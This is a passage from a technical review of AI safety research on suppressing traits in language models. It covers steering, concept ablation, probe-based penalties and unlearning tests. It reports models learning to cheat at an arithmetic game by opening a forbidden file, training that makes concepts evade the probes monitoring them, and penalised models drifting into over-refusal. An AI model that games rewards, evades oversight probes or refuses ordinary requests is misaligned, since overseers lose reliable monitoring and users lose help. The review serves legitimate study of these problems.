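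Triggers tend to be weaker when the model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written itself, the exact inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Benign and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B. Riché and colleagues report that inoculation prompting in Anthropic's reinforcement learning led to 75–90% less emergent misalignment from learning to cheat.

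Moving the method to an earlier stage of training doesn't remove the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied it in mid-training, using an invented token as the cue. On one set of questions, the resulting model scored 0.21 for misalignment by default and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned "quarantine", a word related to the token. No comparable experiment has tested preventative steering in pretraining.

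### Adding a direction or deleting it

Concept ablation removes a direction from the activations that later layers receive, while preventative steering adds more of the same kind of direction. The table shows the effects of both in the one-weight model, for a model that starts without the trait and for one that already has it. It gives the final value of $w$, which is the shift that remains after the developer switches off the intervention.

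| During training on evil answers | Starts at 0 | Starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the direction | 0 | 1 |
| Add it at strength 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add it at strength 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Subtract it at strength 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ablation freezes $w$ at its starting value, as it did with the bird classifier's background weight, but steering can also remove a trait the model already has. The last row fits Drake and Eberstadt's finding that subtracting a persona direction during training made misalignment worse.

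The table leaves out the other directions through which a real network can learn a trait. Ablation doesn't stop the network from using those directions, while steering at the right strength reduces the errors that would lead it to use them. That advantage depends on the vector capturing most of the trait and on the developer choosing a suitable strength, a choice ablation doesn't require.

Before training starts, a developer can partly check the vector by measuring whether it reverses the gradient. Grant and colleagues used this check to predict correctly that the evil vector would protect a model against sycophancy, but that the sycophancy vector would not protect it against evil. On Qwen3-4B, the gradient along the hallucination vector already pointed away from the trait without steering, and steering had almost no effect, lowering the score from 99.2 to 98.5. On the same model, steering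 cut the score for talking like a pirate from 95.2 to 2.5. A vector can pass this check and still give little protection. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering clearly shifted the gradient away from hallucination, but the trained model still scored 86.0, down from 99.3.

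## When a concept is suppressed during training, is it gone or has it moved?

A developer who ablates or penalises a concept during training may find no trace of it with a probe afterwards. Fel and colleagues found three explanations in their experiments. The concept can move to a new direction (re-encoding), fade from the layer (erasure), or survive in a form that linear probes can't detect (nonlinear encoding). They call all three "circumvention", a word they chose because it doesn't imply that the network is trying to hide anything. Their evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch, fine-tuned image models and the post-training of language models, but not from language model pretraining.

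### How a concept grows back

The bird classifier with two activations had no trainable layers below the ablation. In a real network, trainable layers below the ablation can learn to encode the background along another direction in the activations.

Fel and colleagues show how this happens in a network with two linear layers. The input $x$ contains some wanted features and one unwanted feature, $x_u$. An encoder $W$ computes the activations $z = Wx$. A fixed projection $P$ then removes the direction $v$, which carried $x_u$ when the intervention began, and a readout $w$ turns what remains into the output. The column $W_u$ of the encoder determines how $x_u$ enters the activations. With $\delta$ as the error on an example (output minus target) and $\eta$ as the learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes that column by

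$$\Delta W_u = -\eta\,(Pw)\;\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u]$$

The change always points along $Pw$, the part of the readout that remains after the projection. $Pw$ has no component along $v$, so training leaves the old encoding unchanged.

The average $\mathbb{E}[\delta\,x_u]$ measures how strongly the errors depend on the unwanted feature. It is zero in a fully trained network, because otherwise another step could reduce the loss. The projection removes the feature's contribution from the output, so the errors then depend on the feature. If the best prediction uses $x_u$ with a coefficient of 0.5, the average becomes −0.5, assuming $x_u$ has variance 1 and is independent of the wanted features.

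Suppose the surviving readout weight is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first step creates a new encoding of 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The missing coefficient is now 0.45, so the second step adds 0.045. If the readout stays fixed, the new encoding after $n$ steps is

$$0.5\,(1 - 0.9^n),$$

which is about 0.33 after ten steps and almost 0.5 after fifty. The network then predicts as well as it did before the intervention, and a probe along $v$ has no way of detecting the change after the projection.

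Growth starts at full speed because the formula doesn't contain the new encoding. If it did, the encoding would grow slowly at first, when it is close to zero, and might take a long time to become useful. For the same reason, a more precise ablation doesn't help much. An ablation that misses part of the concept gives the regrowth a head start but hardly changes its speed.

Residual networks, including transformers, offer more routes. The residual stream carries the training signal that rebuilds the concept down to every block below the projection. The projection freezes the output weights' component along $v$ only in the last of those blocks, so earlier blocks can still write the concept along $v$. Blocks above the projection can also write it there again, because they add to the full stream. To keep the direction empty, a developer would also have to project it out after every later block.

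### Re-estimating the direction

One remedy is to refresh the intervention periodically by finding the concept's current direction and moving the intervention there. In the numerical example, suppose that each refresh removes the new encoding completely and leaves the readout weight at 1. Refreshing after every step would limit the new encoding to 0.05. Refreshing every ten steps would let it reach 0.33, and every fifty would let it recover almost completely between refreshes. Each refresh also restores the original error, so regrowth starts again at full speed.

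A refresh therefore helps only if it comes before the network has rebuilt much of the concept. How long this takes depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept would still reduce the loss. In the test with birds on matching backgrounds, the network could recover the lost performance by learning to recognise the birds, which gradually removed the benefit of rebuilding the background concept.

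Fel and colleagues measured this while fine-tuning all of DINOv2, the pretrained image model, with the Gradient × Input penalty at its last layer. When they recomputed the background direction every 50 steps, accuracy on the worst group rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. When they recomputed it every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background grew back between refreshes, and accuracy dropped temporarily after refreshes. The right interval could be quite different for another model, because these runs used a very low encoder learning rate of one millionth.

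Refreshing the direction was less important for sycophancy, where the penalty worked as well with a fixed direction as with one that the researchers re-estimated during training. In a 975-step run with the direction updated every ten steps, the original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell only slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A newly trained linear probe still scored 1.

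Refreshing can also damage what the developer wants to keep. The new encoding grows along $Pw$, the direction the readout uses for the wanted features, so removing it also removes some of those features. In a small residual network, another erasure soon after the concept had grown back reduced accuracy to about 50%, although a model that didn't use the concept could have reached 65%. Something similar began to happen in a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on the birds, when the researchers refitted LEACE, which erases all linearly readable information about a concept, at every step. The cosine between the background direction and the bird direction rose from 0.14 to 0.44. The problem doesn't arise everywhere. For sycophancy, the corresponding overlap with the direction of the wanted preferences stayed below 0.1.

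### When a concept fades instead

A projection alone creates no training pressure to erase a concept, so erasure needs a different explanation. It occurred with penalties such as Gradient × Input, which training can also reduce by representing the concept less strongly. Fel and colleagues varied how much gradient could pass through $z \cdot v$, the factor that measures the strength of the representation. The background stayed as readable as in ordinary training below a critical amount of gradient, but above it the original probe abruptly stopped working.

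The result also depended on the network. In DINOv2, photographs of the same type of bird on land and on water ended up with almost the same average activations, but newly trained probes still detected the background with an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.98. A nonlinear probe did little better than a linear one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, so the background was not erased in this run. In ResNet-50, the same penalty left the background linearly readable throughout.

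*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies a simpler case, in which a network learns to stop outputting a feature. The network is an autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Training penalised the output for one feature until it was nearly always zero. When the encoder was kept fixed during this training, restoring a single bias in the output layer afterwards raised the AUROC for detecting the feature from 0.505 to 0.815. The signal was still present but too weak to pass the output's threshold.

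When the encoder trained at the same rate as the rest of the network, the same repair did no better than about chance, with an AUROC of 0.501. The feature's contribution to the four numbers had shrunk to about a hundredth of its original size. Training only the other 15 outputs could also weaken the feature, because it had been interfering with them in the small shared space. Even then, more flexible probes detected traces of it.

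This result is compatible with re-encoding, although the two seem opposite. In the linear model of Fel and colleagues, using the unwanted feature still reduces the training loss, so gradient descent rebuilds it. In the autoencoder, the remaining outputs do better without the feature, so gradient descent removes it. Whether a suppressed concept returns therefore depends partly on whether it would still reduce the loss. Many unwanted concepts would, which is why the network learned them.

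### Equal averages, different spreads

A concept can also stay in a layer without being linearly readable. Let $a$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $b$ be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. A neuron with a ReLU, the common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, computes

$$\text{ReLU}(a+b) = \tfrac12\,(1 + a + b + ab)$$

The equation holds because $a$ and $b$ are always 1 or −1. If the developer subtracts the average effect of the background, $b/2$, the product $ab/2$ remains.

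| Bird | Background | Neuron's output | After subtracting $b/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Water | 2 | 1.5 |
| Land | Water | 0 | −0.5 |
| Water | Land | 0 | 0.5 |
| Land | Land | 0 | 0.5 |

If every combination is equally common, the average in the last column is 0.5 for both backgrounds, so a linear probe can't tell them apart. But the values are spread out for water and identical for land. With only two more ReLU neurons, a later layer can subtract 0.5 and take the absolute value, which gives 1 for water and 0 for land.

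Fel and colleagues found this pattern when they applied LEACE at block 9, an intermediate layer of DINOv2, while fine-tuning the whole model. The original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new one 0.59, but nonlinear probes at the same layer stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, the linear probes worked again. *MANCE* (2026), which introduces another erasure method, describes the same gap between linear and nonlinear probes. LEACE equalizes the average activations with and without the concept, but a nonlinear probe can use the remaining differences in how the activations vary.

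ReLU layers produce nonlinear codes without any special training, so finding the background in such a code doesn't show that training moved it there from scratch. In a small residual network with random weights, a nonlinear probe could recover the unwanted feature almost perfectly after a linear erasure. Training strengthens the code and enables later layers to use it.

The researchers followed this process in networks with one ReLU block below the intervention and one above. They trained each network normally for 10,000 steps, then for another 6,000 with the unwanted feature projected out. Over five runs, the highest possible accuracy was 79.2% with the feature and 60.8% without it.

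With a fixed projection, the networks rebuilt a linear encoding within 100 steps. When the projection was replaced every 20 steps, they also rebuilt one at first, but each new projection brought accuracy back down to about the level possible without the feature. Between steps 600 and 800, accuracy immediately after a new projection rose to within one percentage point of the maximum in all five runs, and it stayed there. By the end, just before the projection was replaced, a linear probe explained only 12–27% of the variation in the unwanted feature, while a nonlinear probe explained about 95%.

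The nonlinear route takes longer because it has two parts that are useless alone. Strengthening the product helps little until a later layer can decode it, and learning to decode it helps little while the product is weak. When the researchers removed the block above the projection, leaving only a linear readout, the network never recovered. Repeated erasure removed the wanted features too, and accuracy ended at chance.

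Frequent refreshing can therefore push a network towards an encoding that is harder to find, but it's unclear how frequent is too frequent. In a separate single run, the network re-encoded the concept only linearly when the refresh interval was 20 steps or more, and the nonlinear code became dominant at intervals of ten steps or fewer. Both results come from toy networks, so neither number can be relied on for larger models.

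### Five levels of monitoring

The answer depends on how one looks for the concept, so Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring. Each level allows more of the original probe to change than the one before.

| Level | What the developer uses after training | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The concept is still readable in the old way |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept has moved to another direction |
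| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The concept survives in a nonlinear code |
| 4 | A new probe at another layer | The concept is readable elsewhere in the network |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The concept appears in the text or behaviour |

After LEACE was applied at block 9, the checks at levels 1 and 2 did not detect the concept, but the level 3 check did. At level 4, a linear probe two layers later also detected it. Level 5 differs from the other checks because it gives no information about what the trained network represents internally.

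A claim that a concept "remains monitorable" means little unless it specifies the level. A developer who keeps using an old probe needs level 1. Level 2 is enough if the developer can collect labelled examples and train a new probe after every training run, but the developer must also know that the old probe has failed.

A concept may still be present after a failure at level 3. Fel and colleagues point out that a network might combine it with several other features, or spread it over many layers or token positions. Success at level 3 doesn't prove that the network uses the concept either, as the network with random weights shows. Their more direct check is to erase the concept again and measure performance immediately. If the model does better than would be possible without the concept, it must still be using it. This is easy in a toy network, where the researchers can calculate the best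 possible accuracy without the concept, but for most real tasks nobody knows that number.

### Cheating at an arithmetic game

To find out which kind of circumvention occurs in language models, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on a game called Countdown. The model reads numbers from a file and must combine them into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The prompt gives only a range for the target. The exact number is in a second file, but the prompt includes an instruction not to open it. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, whether or not the model opened the forbidden file.

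Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model cheated by opening the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Removing the cheating attempts from the training data prevented this rise in only one of three runs.

The researchers then scored cheating with a probe (a direction in the activations) and subtracted the score from the reward. Suppose the model cheats with probability $p$ and the probe gives a score of $s$ when it does, so the expected penalty is $ps$. With $p = 0.5$ and $s = 2$, the penalty is 1. Training can halve this penalty by making the model cheat half as often, or by changing its activations so that the same cheating scores only 1. If the developer treats the score as a plain number, as reinforcement learning normally treats a reward, the update changes only $p$. If gradients also pass through the score, the update can change $s$ directly.

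Every version of the penalty nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and the models then solved 96–98% of the problems without opening the file. A penalty along a random direction had no such effect. Leaving the file unopened doesn't prove that a model solved the problem honestly, though, because the target was always the lowest number in the given range, and a model could learn that instead.

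In the version where gradients passed through the score, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cheating and on permitted behaviour, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. In the other versions, it was still 0.87–0.90. A new linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every version, so training had re-encoded the information in a linearly readable form.

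This is reassuring, but the researchers tested the probes only on records of the original model playing the game, which they fed through the trained models. The results show that the trained models still distinguish cheating from permitted play in those records, but not how well a probe would catch a new form of cheating learned during training.

The change in behaviour did carry over to another task. In chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, the original model opened the file 30% of the time, and the model that had learned to cheat at Countdown opened it 99% of the time. None of the penalised models opened it more than 0.4% of the time, although they had never trained on chess.

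### Harmful answers and the two meanings of "monitorable"

Researchers disagree about whether it's safe to train against a probe, partly because they use different levels of monitoring. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fine-tuned models that answered harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B with refusals disabled. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored the activations for harmfulness, and the gradient passed through the score.

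When the researchers kept the probe fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they kept retraining the probe as the models changed, harmfulness fell substantially. The models rarely refused outright. They often produced broken text or reinterpreted the request. For example, a question about making a bomb led to a recipe for "bomb" chicken fajitas. The same method raised a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's score for honesty under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and its answers stayed coherent.

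Afterwards, newly trained linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 and dishonesty with 0.98–0.99, about as well as before. Libon and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't sacrifice monitoring, which is true at level 2. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and also tested the original probe. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. It fell whether or not the researchers kept retraining the probe used for the penalty.

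The damage came mainly from the gradient through the activations. When Fel and colleagues used the same probe only to compute a reward, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84–0.86. When they added that gradient to a method that lacked it, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 on one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 on the other.

A change in the concept's direction can't be the whole explanation. Under one of the rewards, the difference of means rotated by about 50°, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. A probe can keep working if the activations still differ along its direction, even when most of the difference is along other directions. So a developer who sees a direction move should test the probe before assuming it has failed.

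The best results came when a frozen copy of the original model read each answer and supplied the reward. The model being trained could change the activations in that copy only by writing different text. Harmfulness on a standard set of requests fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the method of Libon and colleagues. However, refusals of harmless requests rose to 14–20%, instead of 2–10%. These comparisons mostly rest on one training run per setting.

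Longer training revealed weaknesses in both approaches. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC on one model was 0.30, so it tended to rate safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87. With the frozen copy, the original probe kept working, but training could still exploit its score through the text. The answers turned into long moralising passages or strings of refusals, and the two models answered only 40% and 58% of harmless requests.

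None of the language models showed clear evidence of a nonlinear code. For harmfulness, a nonlinear probe improved on a linear one by only 0.02–0.04, about the same as in a model trained without the penalty. So re-encoding is the better-supported concern for post-training of this length. Longer or larger runs could give different results, because the nonlinear code was slower to develop in the toy networks.

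### What this means for gradient routing

A network re-encodes a suppressed concept only if the concept would reduce its training error and the network has a trainable path for learning it again. Concept ablation meets both conditions. Gradient routing, as Cloud and colleagues designed it, meets neither on labelled forget examples. It doesn't forbid any direction, so the removable part of the network can supply the capability and keep the error low, while a mask blocks updates to the protected parameters.

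Some evidence suggests that supplying a feature in a fixed place during training discourages the model from encoding it elsewhere. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) found that gradient descent gradually eliminated the model's other encodings of a feature supplied this way. Absorption relies on a similar effect.

But routing doesn't entirely remove the pressure to learn the concept elsewhere. Later versions of gradient routing switch the removable part off for some or all of the general text. Suppose it is off for an article about a famine that includes a paragraph on plant disease. The retained parameters then have to predict that paragraph without the biology stored in the removable part. The resulting error is like the one after an ablation, and by the same derivation, gradient descent should start storing the missing knowledge in the retained parameters.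 How much it stores there depends on how often such passages occur and how much biology they require.

The remaining network can also learn the capability after the developer deletes the removable part. Any further training on text that the capability would help to predict brings the error back, and nothing then blocks the updates, because routing controls where the network learns only during the routed run.

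The experiments on re-encoding therefore don't show whether routing removes a capability. For a routed model, the equivalent of a level 3 test is to train a new reader on the retained part alone. The certificates that Cloud and colleagues trained for handwritten digits were tests of this kind. The main tests of routed language models measured loss or behaviour after deletion. A model can do poorly on those tests even when the retained part still holds information that a new probe, or a little more training, could recover.

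## How can one test whether a removed capability is really gone?

When a developer deletes part of a routed network, the loss on the forget set rises. The model may have lost the knowledge, but the deletion could also have raised the loss by making certain words unlikely everywhere, by producing enormous losses on a handful of words, or by damaging the model in general. The knowledge may also still be in the weights but no longer reach the output. Any of these other causes can make a failed removal look successful, and each needs a different check.

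### Words that have only become less likely

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Deleting neurons can lower the logits of some tokens in every context. Suppose a model gives the correct word "virus" a probability of 0.5 in a sentence about influenza, or odds of 1 to 1. If the deletion divides the odds of "virus" by 100 everywhere, the probability falls to about 0.01 and the loss on that word rises from 0.69 to 4.6. The model still contains the information about where the word belongs, so adding 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, to the word's logit restores the original probability.

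If the knowledge is gone, adding a constant helps much less, because it can correct how often the model predicts a word but not where. For example, it makes "virus" more likely in sentences about bread and bridges as well as in sentences about influenza.

Shilov and colleagues use this difference to calibrate their models. After training, they fit one constant for each of the 50,257 tokens, using both forget and retain text, and report the resulting loss. They calibrate the filtered models the same way. Their routing method, SGTM, passes this check because the high losses on Spanish and on Wikipedia's biology articles described earlier remained after calibration.

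The check could be stricter. The fit weights the loss on retain text 100 times as heavily as the loss on forget text, so it may leave a word suppressed if restoring it would make English predictions even slightly worse. Someone trying to recover the Spanish wouldn't care about slightly worse English predictions. A constant also can't undo suppression that depends on the context, so a model that avoids "virus" only in biology articles would still have a high loss after calibration.

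### A few words with enormous losses

An average loss can hide very uneven behaviour. A model with a loss of 3 on each of 99 tokens and 53 on one other token has an average loss of 3.5, the same as a model with a loss of 3.5 on every token. But the first model's abilities are almost all intact, except that it can no longer produce one word.

Looking at the whole distribution of losses shows whether a few tokens account for a high average. Shilov and colleagues did this for the biology articles and found that SGTM had moderately raised the losses of many tokens, compared with both filtered models, without creating a long tail of extreme values. Its high average therefore isn't explained by a few tokens with extreme losses.

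Roland and colleagues looked at the loss on individual words in three sentences. In a sentence about the herpes virus HSV-1, deleting GRAM's virology module raised the loss mainly on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on grammatical words. Turning the module back on removed the increase. The other two sentences, about cybersecurity and nuclear physics, showed the same pattern, but the researchers chose all three to illustrate the effect.

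A clean removal would be expected to produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the removal was clean. MaxEnt, a post-hoc unlearning method whose effects mostly disappear after a little fine-tuning, produced the same pattern on the same sentences. Per-token losses can therefore reveal a crude failure, but they can't show whether the knowledge is missing or only hidden.

### Knowledge that is still in the weights

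In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the model on some of the removed material and measure how quickly, or how far, the capability returns. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a few updates may be enough to reconnect it to the output, whereas a model that has lost the knowledge has to learn it again from the data.

Researchers usually include a post-hoc unlearning method in these tests as an example of hiding a capability rather than removing it. The most common is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a few layers so that text on the topic to be forgotten produces scrambled activations, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to the MLPs of only three of the model's 16 layers, so it didn't change anything the other layers had stored about biology.

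They then fine-tuned all of each model's parameters on equal amounts of biology and other text, until its loss on biology text was as low as that of a model trained normally on all the text.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter (biology articles removed) | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter (related subjects removed too) | 350 | 92 million |
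| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took as many steps as the strict filter and seven times as many as RMU. The small difference between SGTM and the weak filter means little, because all the step counts are multiples of 25 and the difference may be a single measurement interval.

Full recovery also takes a lot of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used the equivalent of two thirds of the corpus's roughly 137 million biology tokens, and by then the model was mostly being taught biology again. The early part of the curve is more informative about hidden knowledge, and SGTM's loss stayed above the strict filter's for the first 150 steps.

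Cloud and colleagues used much less data. They retrained their 28-million-parameter story models on 64 stories about trees and forests, less than 0.1% of the forest stories in the training data, and recorded the lowest loss each model reached on new forest stories. With complete labels, RMU had produced the highest loss before retraining, but retraining undid most of RMU's effect.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token in text on the subjects to be removed. They fine-tuned the 800-million-parameter models on 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) from each removed subject, making up to 200 passes through this sample and keeping the best result on held-out text. Fine-tuning recovered most of the performance that MaxEnt had removed. GRAM resisted this recovery about as well as filtering did.

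Exact figures are available for a smaller version of the test, which used 128 sequences per topic and the 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The scores are compute ratios, so a score of 1 means the model is as good at the removed topics as a normally trained one.

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
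| Core-only model with adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models were never trained on the removed topics, so the 0.09 rise in their score after training on 128 sequences shows how much of the increase comes from ordinary learning. GRAM's score rose by the same amount, so the test gives no sign of hidden knowledge in GRAM. MaxEnt's score rose by 0.14 and ended close to 1.

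Scores after retraining were also higher when the researchers let GRAM's core learn from the sensitive data. The score on removed story topics after retraining was 0.78 when the core learned from none of this data. When the core learned from every batch, retraining raised the score from 0.89 to 0.97, which is almost complete recovery.

### A model that is bad at everything

A model can also do well on a relearning test because it performs poorly overall. DEMix, the older design with separate experts, was the most robust method on the children's stories, ahead of both GRAM and filtering. It scored 0.26 on the removed topics and only 0.30 after retraining. But its scores on the other topics were just as low, because it had learned little about stories of any kind.

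Routing can cause a milder version of this problem. The 2024 method made the story model worse at all stories, which would raise its loss on forest stories even if it had forgotten nothing about forests. To correct for this, Cloud and colleagues measured how much each model's loss had risen from its own starting point.

Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 1.5 on forest stories, and RMU followed by retraining leaves it at 1.7. A routed model might start at 1.7, because routing has already made it worse, and finish at 1.9 after deletion and retraining. The routed model's final loss is higher, but both losses have risen by 0.2. In the real results with complete labels, the routed model also finished with a higher loss than the RMU model, but the two were equally robust after correcting for their starting losses. Using both methods together worked better than either alone.

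Even with this correction, routing may look more effective than it is. The correction accounts for damage present before the deletion, but not for general damage caused by the deletion itself, which the short repair afterwards may not fully undo.

Shilov and colleagues made a better comparison in an appendix. SGTM's final model was slightly worse on general text than the two filtered models, so they repeated the relearning test from earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, taken at steps 8,500 and 8,000 of a 9,689-step run. At those checkpoints, the filtered models were about as good as SGTM on general text, or very slightly worse.

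SGTM's loss on biology fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, but the two curves then merged, and both models reached the target after about the same number of steps. SGTM stayed ahead of the strictly filtered model only for roughly the first 100 steps. Shilov and colleagues conclude that general damage can't be the whole reason for SGTM's robustness, and that SGTM erased some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

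Both conclusions seem right, but the result is less impressive than the original comparison with strict filtering. SGTM was about as hard to retrain as a model that had never seen the labelled biology articles. Whatever absorption removed beyond the content of those articles did not slow relearning for long.

Severely damaging a model doesn't guarantee removal either. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to Llama 3 8B so strongly that its accuracy on questions it was supposed to still be able to answer fell to 25%. After retraining, its accuracy on the supposedly removed facts was still high.

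### An attack that is too weak

A relearning test shows only whether the chosen amount of fine-tuning can recover a capability. Roland and colleagues used a fine-tuning sample of half a million tokens for every model size, although the larger models had been trained on more data. The sample was about 22% as large as the original training data on each sensitive subject for a model with 50 million parameters, and about 0.2% as large for the model with 5 billion.

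Retraining recovered less of the removed capability as the models grew. Roland and colleagues note that this is expected when a fixed sample becomes a smaller part of the data, so the trend is weak evidence that removal becomes more robust with scale. The comparison between GRAM and filtering at each size is still fair, because both models undergo the same attack. But retraining on half a million tokens is a limited attack, and the researchers expect a larger one to recover part of the capability even from filtered models.

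The result of a fine-tuning test also depends on the training settings. Some unlearning methods are designed to make a model difficult to fine-tune, so a test with a single learning rate may fail to recover knowledge the model still has. Deeb and Roger tested a model treated with one such method, RepNoise, which adds noise to the activations that represent harmful content. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

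### Separating recovery from new learning

Relearning speed has another weakness, even with a strong attack and an undamaged model. A model that regains its knowledge of virology after training on a thousand virology papers may have recovered old knowledge or learned it from the papers. Deeb and Roger argue that the number of training steps doesn't show which happened unless there is a reliable baseline. A model trained on filtered data provides that baseline, but developers who unlearn a finished model usually don't have one.

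Their solution starts from a strict definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a removal method has really erased this fact, the final weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as they would have been if the organisation had been founded in 1949 and the training data had said so. If $\theta$ stands for the weights after training, $U$ for the removal procedure and $Y$ for the correct answer, the condition is

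$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

To estimate whether removed knowledge is really gone, researchers collect independent facts, remove all of them from the model, and randomly divide them into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They then retrain the model on $T$ and test it only on $V$. Learning when a treaty was signed doesn't help anyone guess the year of an unrelated earthquake, so retraining on $T$ can't teach the model the facts in $V$. But if the removal method only taught the model to withhold a whole class of facts, retraining on $T$ may undo this and bring back the facts in $V$ too.

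Deeb and Roger used three collections of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the academic test MMLU, and questions about hazardous knowledge from WMDP with overlapping items removed. In each case they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The unlearning used ordinary prose and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a model couldn't pass just by avoiding one format. They tried six learning rates and kept the best result. Their measure is

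$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, including RMU. This figure slightly overstates the recovery, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original accuracy was 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 53%, so the model has regained about 80% of its original lead over guessing.

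As a control, the researchers made up names and years of birth, then took a model that had never seen any of them and retrained it on $T$. Its accuracy on $V$ reached only 31.2%, close to guessing, so the facts in $T$ reveal very little about those in $V$.

They also built a model known to still contain information it appeared to have lost. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 83%.

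The design works for separate facts but not for skills such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the others. It can also miss knowledge if each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, because uncovering one then doesn't help uncover the others. This would be a serious problem for the memorisation sinks of Ghosal and colleagues, in which every Wikipedia article has its own combination of neurons. If a developer merely switched off the sinks of a hundred articles, retraining on fifty of them might not recover the other fifty, even though all the knowledge was still in the weights.

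Nobody appears to have used this design on a routed model. Cloud and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues all retrained their models on text from the removed subject and measured the loss on other text from the same subject. The two sets share vocabulary, style and many facts, so the results mix recovery with new learning. Model size has been one practical obstacle, since a model with 254 million parameters answers few factual questions correctly even before anything is removed. Size is less of an obstacle at 5 billion parameters.

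### Counting the bits

Research on elicitation, which means bringing out abilities a model already has, offers another way to tell a hidden capability from one that is gone. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure how much information about a task a model absorbs during fine-tuning. A model with a hidden ability should need to absorb little, while a model without it has to learn it from the data.

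Their measure, excess description length or EDL, adds up how much worse the model did on each example, just before training on it, than the finished model does on new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};\,x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\Big]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ after training on the previous ones, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. The sum includes only the first pass through the data, even if training continues after that.

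Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per example and end at 0.5 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The first improves steadily over the first ten examples and then stays at 0.5. Over those ten, its loss averages 0.75 bits above its final value, so its EDL is about 7.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 750 bits. Both models have the same losses before and after fine-tuning, but the first almost certainly had the ability already.

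The paper by Donoway and colleagues develops the theory and illustrates it with toy models, not with unlearned or routed networks. It also explains that a model often improves quickly at first because it picks up the format of the answers, which has little to do with the capability and would complicate relearning tests. A low EDL is evidence of hidden ability only if the final loss is also low, because a model that learns nothing from fine-tuning also absorbs almost no information.

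The measure would be easy to add to existing experiments, since it requires only the losses during the first pass and one loss at the end. It has no threshold that separates recovery from learning, so one would still need a filtered model for comparison. If a routed and a filtered model reached the same final loss on virology, but the routed one absorbed far fewer bits in getting there, it probably still had some knowledge of virology in its retained parameters.

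### A protocol for routed models

The checks can be combined into one experiment. Suppose a developer wants to know whether deleting a virology module really removes the model's virology capability. The developer would carry out the steps below in order.

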